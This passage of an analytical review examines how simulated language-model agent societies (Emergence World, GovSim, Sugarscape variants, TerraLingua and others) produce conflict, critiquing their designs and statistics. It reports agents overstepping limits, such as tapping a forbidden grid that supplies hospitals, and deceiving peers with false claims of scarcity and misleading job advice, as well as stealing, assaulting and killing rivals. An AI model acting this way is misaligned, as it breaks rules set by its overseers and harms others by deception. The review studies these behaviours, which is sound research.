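| Role instructions | Bundled with the scenario | Fixed, except for the newcomer |
| Permitted actions | Bundled with the scenario | Fixed, with no attack or theft |
| Language model | Fixed | Varied |

GovSim agents have no position, cannot get hurt and never need to eat. Their prompts name a location, such as the lake, but an agent can take any amount of fish without going anywhere. They still exhausted the shared resource in most of the 2024 runs, so agents can ruin a commons without having bodies.

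As in the appropriation study, this is evidence about conflict only if depletion counts as conflict even when it results from miscalculation. GovSim agents cannot attack each other or steal a catch, and they all have the same rights to the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces a variant, SovSim, in which one agent may seize everything left in the pool. This allows a more openly hostile act without giving the agents bodies.

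These results don't show what would happen if GovSim agents had bodies. If they had to travel to the lake, they might fish more slowly and give the stock time to recover. Being able to hit each other could also protect the fish, as it protected the apples in the appropriation study, though with more violence. But hunger might make agents take more in the first month, and limited sight would let them hide large catches that GovSim now makes public.

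Vezhnevets and colleagues describe a possible Concordia simulation of a fishing village, in which a second game master takes over whenever someone goes fishing and handles the trip in more detail. A researcher could put GovSim's stock and growth rule into the simulation's code, then compare villagers who have to go to the lake with agents who only name a number. If villagers could land at most 15 tons per trip, the researcher could add a third group that names numbers under the same limit, to measure how much of any difference came from slower fishing.

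## Towns of language-model agents

In a simulated town, ordinary code tracks each language-model agent's position and checks whether the agent is close enough for the action it chooses. This makes the positions more reliable than those a Concordia game master describes. Early towns gave agents almost no way to hurt each other. In Emergence World, which a company released in 2026, agents can run out of energy, steal, punch and burn buildings. Its main experiment varied the language model but kept the agents' bodies the same.

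### Smallville and Project Sid

DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026), a Chinese press account, traces these simulations back to Smallville, a town of 25 ChatGPT agents that researchers at Stanford and Google built in 2023. Park, O'Brien and colleagues introduced the town in *Generative Agents*. Each agent keeps a memory stream, a dated list of sentences about what it has seen and done. Before each decision, the software retrieves the memories that score highest for recency, importance and relevance. Now and then the agent also reflects, drawing general conclusions from its memories and storing those too. It uses these memories and conclusions to plan its day.

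To test these parts, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents and asked 100 people to rank the answers by how believable they were. Answers from the full design ranked highest, and the rankings fell as the researchers took away the agents' reflection, then also their planning, and then also their record of events. Because the researchers never removed planning alone, the test doesn't show what planning adds for an agent that can still reflect. It also measured only believability, so it can't show whether memory makes agents hold grudges. Park and colleagues separately tracked how news spread. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about a Valentine's Day party that only one had known about at the start.

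Smallville's agents ate breakfast in imitation of people, but skipping it did them no harm because the program did not track hunger or health. It also had no rules for theft or injury. Park and colleagues thought the agents were too polite and cooperative, and suspected that ChatGPT's training was the reason. The lack of conflict in Smallville is therefore not evidence that agents with a location are peaceful.

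In 2024, the startup Altera put agents into Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and build things. Its paper, *Project Sid*, describes groups of agents, the largest with 1,000 or more. Each agent runs separate modules at the same time for tasks such as memory, social awareness and setting goals, and a central controller keeps what the agent says consistent with what it does. When the researchers removed the social modules, agents no longer settled into distinct jobs. The researchers also measured how many kinds of item agents collected, whether they followed changes to a tax law, and how a parody religion spread. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project ran for four hours, or 12 days in the game.

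Minecraft can include hunger, injury and weapons, depending on the settings. But Altera's main measures did not count attacks or thefts, so they provide no rate of violence to compare with other worlds.

### Five worlds with different models

Emergence AI, a New York company, created Emergence World. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes the company as an enterprise AI startup. The paper's six authors all work there, so the company designed the world, ran the experiment and judged the results.

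Akkil and colleagues set up five worlds with ten agents each. All five had the same agent names and roles, starting resources, map of more than 40 places, and set of more than 120 tools (the actions an agent can take). Four worlds each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Each world was supposed to run for 15 days.

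The researchers ran each configuration several times but report one representative run per world. They found that the numbers varied between runs but the general character of each world did not. The table below combines their results with the crime totals in Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a blog post on the same experiment. A crime here is a successful punch, theft or arson. The daily rates are the totals divided by the approximate number of days each world lasted.

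| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Crimes per day | Verified false claims of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | About 46 | 3 |
| Grok | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | About 46 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | About 0.3 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | About 23 | 7 |

A running total of crimes makes a world look more peaceful if its agents die early. The Gemini world had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok world, but it also lasted almost four times as long, so their daily rates were about the same. Akkil and colleagues also report crimes as a share of all actions, and these figures were similar too, at 5.3% for Gemini and 4.6% for Grok.

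Two of the four single-model worlds survived and two died out, and each pair had one world with much crime and one with little, so survival was not a good indicator of crime either. Agents in Emergence World die only when their energy runs out or the others vote to remove them, so a punch cannot kill directly. Theft can contribute to a death, because agents need money to recharge.

Press reports often linked the Grok world's crimes to its extinction. *Užasavajuća simulacija otkrila pravu istinu*, an article in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz, describes a society that collapsed in a spiral of violence and retaliation. It divides the 183 crimes into 106 assaults, 71 thefts and 6 arsons. That many thefts could have left some agents unable to pay for energy. But the GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes and also died out, because they failed to do what they needed to survive. The Grok agents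 might have failed in the same way, and the totals alone can't show how many of them would have lived without the thefts.

### Needs and places

An agent in Emergence World has four needs, energy, knowledge, self-care and influence, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Energy falls constantly, and an agent dies if its energy reaches zero. To recharge, the agent has to go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements at a landmark called Victory Arch, where the other agents vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits.

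A thief takes all of a victim's credits, up to ten, so one successful theft can bring in more than three times what an agent starts with. The software then sends the thief home, where agents recharge. The victim and anyone nearby learn who did it, so how much a thief loses by stealing depends mostly on how the other agents respond.

The need for influence gives agents a reason for violence even when they have plenty of energy. They can refill their influence by getting proposals passed, writing blog posts or posting on the town's noticeboard. They can also refill it by hugging, kissing, flirting with, intimidating or punching someone, although the same passage of their instructions warns that physical violence is criminal. *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* similarly rewards successful attacks with a feeling of competence.

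Writing takes more effort than punching, because a separate language model reviews each blog post and rejects poor ones. A model that writes little might turn to violence as an easier source of influence. The Grok world fits this idea, with only 18 public posts compared with 249 in the Claude world, and a much lower daily rate. But the Gemini agents published 281 posts and still committed the most crimes, so a shortage of peaceful ways to gain influence does not explain their behaviour.

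Location matters because many tools work only in certain places. Agents have to visit the library to do research and the police station to file a complaint. Akkil and colleagues say that agents can vote only at the town hall, but their list of tools includes no such restriction. To move, an agent names a place and the software changes the agent's position.

The town's agents know much more about their world than agents in Melting Pot or Neural MMO, whose sight is limited. Every agent's instructions include where all the others currently are and roughly how many credits they have, so a thief doesn't have to search for a rich victim. This also removes some of the private information that Fearon considered a cause of war, though an agent still can't know for certain how a victim will respond.

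Agents have memories that last throughout a run: a log of events, diaries they write themselves, and a record of their relationships that includes trust and past conflicts. At each turn, the software lists an agent's current tensions with others alongside its friendships, which could keep a quarrel going for days. The first fight in the Grok world did not require these memories. An agent called Blackbox punched another called Anchor, and Anchor hit back within the same minute.

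### Roles and tool descriptions

Each agent also has a profession with written instructions, some of which encourage conflict. Anchor is the town's Conflict Mediator, but the designers tell it to manufacture "productive conflict" and suggest physical confrontations as one way to do it. They tell Blackbox, the Intel Specialist, to take what it can and turn information into leverage. Flora, the Resource Strategist, is allowed to use resources to destabilise rivals. Other roles are gentler, such as Lovely's, which is to organise events and preserve the town's history.

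The first fight suggests that agents paid attention to these instructions. Anchor's role describes complacency as the enemy, and Anchor promised to "punch the complacency out" when it hit Blackbox. But Blackbox had struck first, so Anchor was also retaliating. The Conflict Mediator had the same instructions in the Claude world, where nobody committed a crime, so the role may encourage violence in some models but not others.

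The descriptions of the three criminal tools say that the act is illegal or criminal, but also explain how it works. The description of arson adds that an agent should use it only if its character is driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could take this as a warning or as an invitation to play such a character. Akkil and colleagues say they included these tools to create moral dilemmas and see how agents would respond.

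It is less clear that the agents knew they were not supposed to lie. Akkil and colleagues list deception and hoarding among the acts they prohibited, but the warnings they reproduce from the agents' instructions cover only violence and theft, and the arson tool carries its own warning. None of the five articles in the town's original constitution forbids lying. In defining their measure of deception, Akkil and colleagues say that deception breaks no explicit rule. So, unlike an agent that punched someone, an agent that lied may not have ignored a clear warning.

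All agents are also instructed to favour action over talk. They are told that empty talk makes them lose energy and influence faster, and are encouraged to hug, kiss and flirt. These actions require agents to be in the same place, so the instruction probably brings them together more often. It could therefore increase opportunities for assault as well as affection.

The table lists the main drivers of conflict in the four single-model worlds and the mixed one.

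| Variable | Across the four single-model worlds | Within the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Position, energy need and damageable state | Fixed | Fixed |
| Scarcity | Same rules and starting credits | Same rules and starting credits |
| Payoffs from crime | Same rules | Same rules |
| Memory system and communication tools | Fixed | Fixed |
| Role instructions | Same ten roles | Bundled with the model |
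| Permitted actions | Fixed | Fixed |
| Language model | Varied for all ten agents at once | Bundled with the role |

### Crimes that require a location

The software blocks a punch unless the agent is close to its target. It also blocks a theft unless the thief is near enough to pick the victim's pocket, and arson unless the arsonist is at or near the building. The crime total can therefore include only acts that depend on location.

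If a researcher removed the map from the Gemini world but left these checks in place, the number of crimes would fall from 683 to zero, even if the agents were just as hostile as before. This result would follow from the rules of the tools, and a researcher could predict it without running the experiment, so it would not show that having a location caused the 683 crimes.

Agents can lie from any location because they can speak to the whole town or send a private message without being near the recipient. Akkil and colleagues looked for deception by having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 actions across the five worlds. They then checked each suspected lie against the record of credits and other data.

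The Claude world had 18 confirmed false claims of scarcity. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent it one, when the record showed that it still had some. Getting a credit this way is a form of conflict because it takes the credit from another agent against that agent's interest. The count doesn't measure how much agents gained from these claims. Still, some agents tried to exploit others in a world where no crimes were counted.

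These counts don't show that the Claude agents were the least honest. A single lie told to five neighbours counts as five, and the 29 suspected lies in the Claude world came from about six episodes. Akkil and colleagues excluded 11 of the 29 that were part of planned experiments with false information, which left 18. The Claude world also lasted much longer than the Grok world. Claude agents made 1.2 false claims per day and Grok agents about 1, a small difference given such low counts.

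The classifier could also have missed lies. It belongs to the same model family as the Gemini agents, and Akkil and colleagues warn that this may have made it more lenient towards them. But it also labelled some true reports of theft or arson in the Gemini and mixed worlds as lies.

These lies can help researchers separate the effects of two parts of having a body, a location and a need for energy. The claim that an agent is about to shut down works because agents need energy, so it would work equally well if a researcher removed the map but kept that need. If the researcher removed the need instead, other agents would have little reason to believe a plea for credits. Researchers could therefore count these claims to measure conflict both with and without a location, which they cannot do with the crime total.

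Agents can also kill a member of the town by voting to remove it, which requires 70% in favour and does not count as a crime. Emergence AI reports that one agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for her own removal. A world could record no crimes even if it removed members against their will, or if agents kept their credits while a neighbour ran out of energy.

Gizmodo's *Researchers put AI models in charge of a simulated society* criticised the experiment for apparently not defining a crime. This criticism is fair of the company's blog post, which mentions explicit prohibitions but does not explain what the totals count. The paper defines the measure but applies it inconsistently. Its definition leaves out intimidation, yet it attributes three violations to an agent called Kade, one threat and two thefts.

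Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. The blog post gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. That breakdown includes 28 arsons by Flora, while another passage gives 56. These differences don't change the order of the five worlds, but they make comparisons between individual agents less reliable.

### Whether the language model caused the differences

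When defining their measure of crime, Akkil and colleagues argue that a high count under identical rules points to the model rather than the environment. But elsewhere they describe their general observations as illustrations, not causal claims about the models, and the company's blog post has a similar disclaimer.

The design does support a causal claim about the differences between the four single-model worlds. The agents started with the same roles, rules and resources, so the choice of model is the obvious explanation for a gap as large as 0 to 683. The general pattern also held when the company repeated the runs "several times", but the strength of this evidence is uncertain without the number of runs for each world and how much the results varied.

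A whole run is a better unit of analysis than a single agent, because the ten agents in a world are not independent. If one agent punches another, the victim may hit back and a third may join in, so a single early incident could lead to dozens of crimes. With one reported run per world, a reader has four data points for four models and can't calculate how much of the difference between the models comes from chance.

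The 683 crimes required both the model and the environment, which Akkil and colleagues also present as competing explanations. The town made crime possible and sometimes useful, and the Gemini agents could not have punched anyone without the tool its designers provided. The Claude agents had the same tool and did not use it, so the difference between the two worlds comes from the model.

The models also differed in more than which company made them. The Grok world used a version labelled as non-reasoning, meaning it does not work through a problem at length before answering. Akkil and colleagues describe the models as cheaper "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions, but Claude Sonnet is not the smallest model its maker sells. Each agent's instructions also name the model that powers it, so the text differed slightly between worlds. An agent that had read about its model's reputation might have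 tried to match it. The differences in outcome between worlds could therefore come partly from size, reasoning or the name in the instructions.

Changing the model in a single-model world also changes every agent's neighbours. A Grok agent lives with nine other Grok agents, so it may attack because it is aggressive or because the others keep attacking it. To separate these explanations, a researcher could put one Grok agent among nine Claude agents and one Claude agent among nine Grok agents, giving the lone agent the same role in both worlds. Together with the two single-model worlds, these would cover all four combinations of an agent's own model and its neighbours' model.

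### What happened in the mixed world

The mixed world is a first step in that direction. Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model's agents broke the rules there and in a world with only that model's agents.

| Model | Share of actions in its own world | Share of actions in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

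They call this pattern normative drift, meaning that agents adjust to the norms of those around them. They think the more peaceful majority restrained the Grok agents. This is plausible, but Grok also ran different sets of roles in the two worlds. The figure for the Grok world covers all ten roles, including the Conflict Mediator and the Resource Strategist. In the mixed world, Grok ran only the scientist, the architect and the intelligence specialist. Comparing only those three roles across both worlds would remove this problem.

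Akkil and colleagues also conclude that violation rates depend on the model, not the role. Their example is Kade, the Risk Researcher, who broke the rules in 3.6% of actions in the all-Grok world and in 0.07% when running on Claude in the mixed world. Kade's role was the same in both, but the model and the neighbours both changed, so this comparison cannot show which of them caused the difference.

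The three Gemini agents in the mixed world committed very different numbers of crimes. Of the 237 crimes in the paper's breakdown, Flora committed 114 and Mira committed 102. Anchor, whose role was to create conflict, committed only three. Anchor also acted much less often, but crimes were still only 0.6% of its actions, compared with 7.8% of Flora's and 3.1% of Mira's. Flora's rate was thirteen times Anchor's, and the model alone can't explain that difference because both agents run on Gemini. Their roles and personal histories may have contributed. According to ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, Flora and Mira became romantic partners and set fire to several buildings.

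The most widely reported result is that Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed world but none in the all-Claude world. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Kade committed all of the Claude agents' crimes. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and stole from her twice. Nobody burned anything in the all-Claude world, so Kade had no comparable reason to retaliate there. An agent with the same norms in both worlds might have behaved as Kade did.

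The numbers for Kade are also small. Kade made 4,122 actions in the mixed world, three of them violations, and 1,826 actions in the all-Claude world. At the mixed-world rate, one would expect

1,826 × 3 / 4,122 ≈ 1.3

violations in the all-Claude world. If violations happened independently at that rate, there would be about a 26% chance of seeing none. Including the other nine agents in the all-Claude world would make zero violations more surprising, but most of those agents had roles that Claude did not play in the mixed world. The events leading up to the thefts are better evidence than the rates, and they suggest retaliation.

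Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached its natural limit or that the agents may have begun to restrain each other. A simpler explanation is that there were fewer possible attackers and victims, since the blog post dates the plateau to the time when seven of the ten agents died. Mira, who had committed more than two-fifths of the crimes in the paper's breakdown, also voted herself out of the town. Plotting crimes per living agent would help show whether the survivors had become more peaceful.

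### Outside reactions and the authors' limitations

Most press coverage repeated the company's account, and there is little published criticism of the design. The coverage also tended to make the results sound more uniform than they were. Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* (2026), for example, begins by describing chaos in all five worlds, although the Claude world kept all its agents and had a crime count of zero. Avaz does include a warning from the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, that the results do not directly predict what would happen in the real world.

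Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers attribute the crimes to the agents having had enough time to develop distinct personalities and behaviour. This explanation fits the Grok world poorly, because the first fight there broke out within hours and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. These agents did not need a long run to become violent, though one may be necessary to see how a society develops.

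Akkil and colleagues note that they tested only one set of ten agents and roles, over one length of time. They also warn that more powerful models might behave differently and that punches and votes are imperfect measures of crime and governance. The agents had access to live news and the internet, which the researchers could not fully control. The platform lets users turn these sources off, so a later experiment could make the conditions more alike.

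More runs would help settle the question about models, but they would not show what the agents' bodies contributed, because every agent in all five worlds had a position, needed energy and could suffer harm. The Claude world shows that agents can have all of these features, along with scarce credits and the means to attack, and still commit no counted crimes, but not whether the Gemini agents would have been less hostile without bodies.

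Theft would be the easiest crime to use for such a test. The software checks that a thief is near the victim, and a designer could remove that check to let agents steal from anywhere. The designer could keep the amount taken, the warning that theft is illegal and the certainty of being identified the same, but would have to stop sending thieves home after each theft so that movement did not differ between the two versions. Running both versions with and without energy loss would then separate the effect of needing to be near a victim from the effect of needing energy. The comparison would have to leave out punches and arson, because they have no obvious equivalent at a distance.

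The choice of model would matter in this test too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 might steal nothing in any of the four versions, which would leave no differences to measure. A model that steals only some of the time would be more informative.

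## Language-model experiments that vary scarcity, memory or population

Every town in the Emergence World experiment had the same energy rule, memory system and number of agents, so the experiment can't show how those conditions affect conflict. Other researchers have varied them in smaller simulations. In one grid world, agents attacked more under scarcity, but in another they were more aggressive when food was plentiful.

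### Attacks between starving agents

Sugarscape, which Epstein and Axtell introduced in 1996, is a simulation where simple agents collect sugar on a grid to stay alive. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, by Masumori and Ikegami, replaces those agents with language models. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1 and reproducing uses 150. Each food source provides 50 units. Agents see a small area around them and remember their last three steps. They can share energy with agents in view, or kill them and take what they have.

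Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents no goal, but told them that running out of energy means death and that killing others is a way to get more. To test extreme scarcity, they put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food on the map. In a separate test, they told a single agent to fetch treasure, either by a safe route or across a poison zone that would soon kill it.

| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Complied despite the poison |
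|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

The paper does not state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials. Its attack rate fell to 16.7% when an added sentence told it that it was a player in a simulation game. The abstract attributes attack rates above 80% to "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o had a rate that high. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

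These results don't show that scarcity caused the attacks, because there was no matching test with plenty of food. Masumori and Ikegami ran larger simulations with food and up to 60 agents, where GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked occasionally. But those agents could also reproduce, had many neighbours and did not all start next to a single starving rival. Giving the two adjacent agents 200 units each, or putting food beside them, would have changed only the scarcity.

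Killing could not keep an agent alive for long either. An agent that stood still would last about 20 steps, and taking 20 units from its neighbour would give it about 20 more. But the agents could not know this, because there might have been food just out of sight.

The poison test helps check whether the attacks came from a general drive to survive. If they did, the same models should have avoided the poison and attacked. GPT-4o did both, but Claude-3.5-Haiku and GPT-4.1-mini usually avoided the poison and never attacked. GPT-4o-mini had the same pattern, though it complied only half the time on the safe route. Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked in half its trials and always went for the treasure despite the poison. Across these models, avoiding death and killing for energy seem to be separate tendencies.

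*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) compares scarcity with plenty. Four agents running the same model try to survive for 13 turns and use 1 unit of power per turn. In three separate rooms, they can draw from a shared battery, give each other power, or tap an electricity grid. Their instructions forbid using the grid because it supplies hospitals and homes. At the medium and high resource levels, agents start with enough power to survive without drawing any more.

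Groups of Qwen-2.5-72B agents tapped the grid an average of 31.3 times per run under scarcity and 19.7 times with high resources. Five of the eleven models changed their behaviour significantly with the resource level, while Claude-3.5-Haiku almost never used the grid at any level. Scarcity therefore increased harmful behaviour in some models but was neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The victims were people outside the simulation who could not retaliate, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about conflict between agents.

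Mohammadi and Yavari also tested a kind of memory. They first gave agents artificial feedback about guilt after each use of the grid, then added a lasting record of it. Under scarcity, the record reduced Qwen's average from 6.9 uses to 3.9. But each entry included a statement that the agent felt guilty and wanted to put things right, so the drop may have come from that statement as much as from remembering the event.

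### Food supply and crowding

In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (2026), Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues ran another version of Sugarscape with a range of food supplies. Fifty GPT-4o-mini agents start on a square grid, where they can move, stay, reproduce or attack a neighbour. The agent with more sugar almost always wins a fight, and the winner kills the loser and takes everything it has. Agents know how much sugar they have but not how much their neighbours have.

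Moroni and colleagues set the average amount of sugar per cell at six levels from 0.5 to 3. They tested all six on grids of 20 by 20 and 30 by 30, and the two lowest on a 50-by-50 grid. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 200 steps per run. Attacks made up about 4–5% of decisions when sugar was scarce and 2–3% when it was plentiful, though they describe the relationship as weak and noisy. Players in Gathering also fired more when apples grew back slowly.

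Because the grid size varied while the starting population stayed at 50, the design can also help separate scarcity from crowding. Two of the combinations have almost the same amount of sugar per agent:

- 20 × 20 cells × 3 units = 1,200 units, or 24 per agent
- 50 × 50 cells × 0.5 units = 1,250 units, or 25 per agent

Agents occupy 12.5% of the cells on the small grid at the start and 2% on the large one. A researcher could compare attacks in the two grids to estimate the effect of crowding with food per agent held roughly constant.

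The population fell towards its final level about twice as fast on the large grid as on the smaller one (0.042 per step compared with 0.021). The same amount of food seems to be scarcer in practice when agents have to walk further to reach it. If so, limited movement creates some of the scarcity, and scarcity partly mediates the effect of having a body. The comparison is rough because the researchers drew the agents' sight range and rate of sugar use at random for each run, and both strongly affected survival.

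Those random draws could be useful because they varied sight and energy need, which are bodily traits, independently of the food supply. Sorting the runs by how fast agents use sugar would show whether agents that need more food attack more often.

The study mainly aimed to test whether agents would spare their relatives. Each agent inherited a number between −1 and 1, and its instructions said that a greater difference between two agents' numbers made them more aggressive towards each other. The difference in numbers had almost no effect on attacks. The average difference between an agent and its neighbours was 0.645 when it attacked and 0.606 when it did something else, which explained less than 0.1% of the variation in attacks. Every version included the statement about aggression, so the study can't show whether the statement raised the overall attack rate.

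Agents were more likely to attack when they had more sugar than their target. The attack rate was about 2.6% when they were ahead by more than 100 units and 0.8% when they were slightly behind. Moroni and colleagues suggest that agents were estimating their neighbours' strength. A simpler possibility is that agents with a lot of sugar were more willing to attack anyone. They would usually be richer than their targets, so the same pattern would appear even if they made no estimate.

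### More food and more aggression

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, reports more aggression in a grid world with plentiful food than in all but one of the versions with scarce food. The world starts with 20 agents, all running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on a 50-by-50 grid. They need food, live for at most 100 steps and can give energy to a neighbour or take it. They can also leave written notes, called artifacts, that may remain after they die.

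The researchers ran eight versions with five random seeds each, for up to 3,000 steps. The table covers the six most relevant to scarcity, memory, artifacts and motivation. "History" is the number of past steps an agent can see.

| Version | Food | History | Other change | Average duration (steps) | Aggression per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Scarce, concentrated | 1 | None | 1,671 | Below 0.093 |
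| Long Memory | Scarce, concentrated | 20 | None | 755 | Below 0.093 |
| Abundance | Plentiful, evenly spread | 20 | None | 419 | 0.093 |
| Inert | Scarce, concentrated | 1 | Agents cannot see artifacts | 2,251 | 0.12 |
| No Motivation | Scarce, concentrated | 1 | Instructions contain only the world's rules | 1,590 | Below 0.093 |
| Creative | Scarce, concentrated | 1 | Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | Below 0.093 |

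These aggression figures are tags per agent, averaged across runs, not shares of actions. A language model from the Claude family read each agent's log, tagged events such as aggression and then checked its tags against the log. A value of 0.12 means about 12 aggression tags for every 100 agents, and a single agent could account for several of them. The measure doesn't adjust for how long agents live, so well-fed agents could score higher simply because they have more time to act.

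Aggression was highest in the Inert version, where agents could write artifacts but not see them. This version had the same food supply, memory and instructions as Core, so the comparison supports the claim that access to artifacts reduced aggression. The researchers think shared notes helped agents coordinate and form norms.

Artifacts also gave agents a non-violent way to compete. One agent left a note warning that food was scarce in the south, and its private reasoning shows that it wanted to keep rivals away. If nobody could read such notes, agents may have had to rely more on taking energy directly. The Inert condition therefore removes both a way to cooperate and a way to deceive, and the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

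Abundance differs from Core in both food and memory, so comparing them would confound the effects of food and memory. Long Memory is a better comparison because its agents also see 20 past steps. Aggression was higher in Abundance than in Long Memory, which suggests that the change in food increased it. But food was both more plentiful and more evenly spread in Abundance, so the amount, the layout or both could explain the increase. No version combined plentiful food with a short memory, so it is unclear whether food would have had the same effect on agents that remember less.

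The researchers suggest that agents with enough food were free to defend territory instead of cooperating to survive. The difference could also arise because well-fed agents carry more energy, so robbing them yields more. A designer could test this explanation by limiting how much energy an agent can take from another while keeping the food supply the same.

For a second measure, the researchers used records of contact, messages, gifts and thefts to divide agents into communities, then had the language model tag each community's combined logs. After they adjusted for community size, Abundance had the highest scores for aggression (0.33), dominance, punishment and fights over territory. The individual and community scores use different units and count different things, so the rise from 0.093 to 0.33 does not mean that aggression more than tripled.

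The higher community score in Abundance is not clearly due to more frequent contact. In Abundance, 15% of all possible pairs of agents interacted, compared with 5% in Inert, but the Inert runs lasted more than five times as long and no agent lived for more than 100 steps. Many of the possible pairs in Inert were therefore agents who were never alive at the same time, which would lower the percentage even if living agents met just as often.

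Changing the agents' motivation strongly affected survival. Agents whose instructions encouraged creativity wrote many artifacts, neglected food and died out after an average of 108 steps. The Inert population had the most aggression per agent and lasted the longest. So, as in Emergence World, survival time is a poor guide to how peaceful a population was.

All these differences come from five runs per version, and aggressive acts were rare throughout. Tagging every version with the same language model makes the versions easier to compare, but directly counting energy thefts per agent-step would measure conflict better.

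### Energy needs without a map

In *The Energy Society*, a simulation by Hansen and colleagues, five agents need energy but there is no map, so physical closeness can't be why they compete or help each other. Any agent can choose any job or donate to any other agent, and all of them can see how much energy the others have.

The researchers expected the agents to struggle when there were 6 jobs per round instead of 12, but the results were mixed. The table shows the average number of rounds, out of 30, that each agent was active with 12 jobs and then with 6.

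| Model | Told to maximise its own energy | Told to maximise the group's energy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 → 30.0 | 23.8 → 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 → 30.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 → 30.0 | 28.8 → 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 → 9.2 | 19.2 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 → 7.2 | 10.4 → 9.8 |

Qwen3-8B ran out of energy sooner under both goals, but the three smallest models stayed active for at least as long as they had before jobs were removed. Under the group goal, Nemotron's earnings rose from 0.91 to 1.27 units per unit spent, and Qwen3.5-4B's rose from 0.86 to 1.28. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list of jobs was easier to think about. Agents use energy for every token they generate, so removing jobs reduced the energy they used as well as their opportunities to earn it.

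The cut may also have been too mild to create real scarcity, since six jobs were still enough for five agents to have one each. Only the best-paid jobs were in short supply, with two per round worth 800 units.

With fewer jobs, agents told to maximise their own energy still donated nothing. This version had no sabotage, so the closest measure of rivalry is the number of collisions, in which several agents choose the same job and those who solve it split the reward. Collisions rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run under the individual goal and from 8.6 to 10 under the group goal.

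This increase does not show that agents became more competitive. If three agents picked jobs at random, the expected number of collisions per round would rise by nearly 90%, from about 0.24 with 12 jobs to 0.44 with 6, while the actual increases were 34% and 16%. Agents also chose their jobs without knowing the others' final choices, so a collision may be an accident.

Another version comes closer to reducing the need for energy. In the baseline, the energy an agent spends each time it calls its model is

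0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens and S is the size of the model. Hansen and colleagues removed √S so that all models would pay the same rate. This also made every model cheaper to run, by half for those of size 4 and by two-thirds for the one of size 9. Nobody ran out of energy, and all donations stopped, even under the group goal. Agents with a shared goal apparently gave energy to reactivate others rather than to even out their resources, so in this simulation the threat of deactivation led to helping.

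Without memory, agents took more risks. The share of attempts at the hardest jobs rose from 38.1% to 56.6% under the individual goal, and by a similar amount under the group goal. Collisions changed little. This version also had no sabotage, which left agents little to avenge, so it provides almost no evidence about whether memory leads to retaliation.

Removing the discussion before each decision raised collisions to about 21 per run under both goals. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discussion is important for coordination. But discussion also uses energy, so without it agents stayed active for longer and had more chances to collide. Even with discussion, the version with equal token costs had 19 to 20 collisions per run, and all five agents stayed active throughout. Some of the increase without discussion may therefore come from having more active agents. Comparing collisions per pair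 of active agents would help separate the two explanations.

Agents also competed more subtly in their discussions. Those told to maximise their own energy were more likely to recommend the same job to several others, who would have to share a reward if they followed the advice, while planning to do something else themselves. An agent can do this without a location or a weapon, as long as it can influence its rivals.

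### Overload in a population of seven

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) varied scarcity and three features of the population: whether the agents use different language models, learn from results, and form groups. There is no map. In each round, seven agents separately decide whether to try to use a resource that can serve C of them, where C ranges from 1 to 6. If no more than C agents try, those who tried gain 1 point and the rest lose 1. If more than C try, the resource overloads, so those who tried lose 1 point and the rest gain 1.

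The models are small and old, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and they do not reason about the game. Each receives a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next number. The software adds up the probabilities the model gives to the numbers from 0 to C. This total, q, is the predicted chance that demand will stay within capacity. The agent then tries to use the resource with probability

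pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

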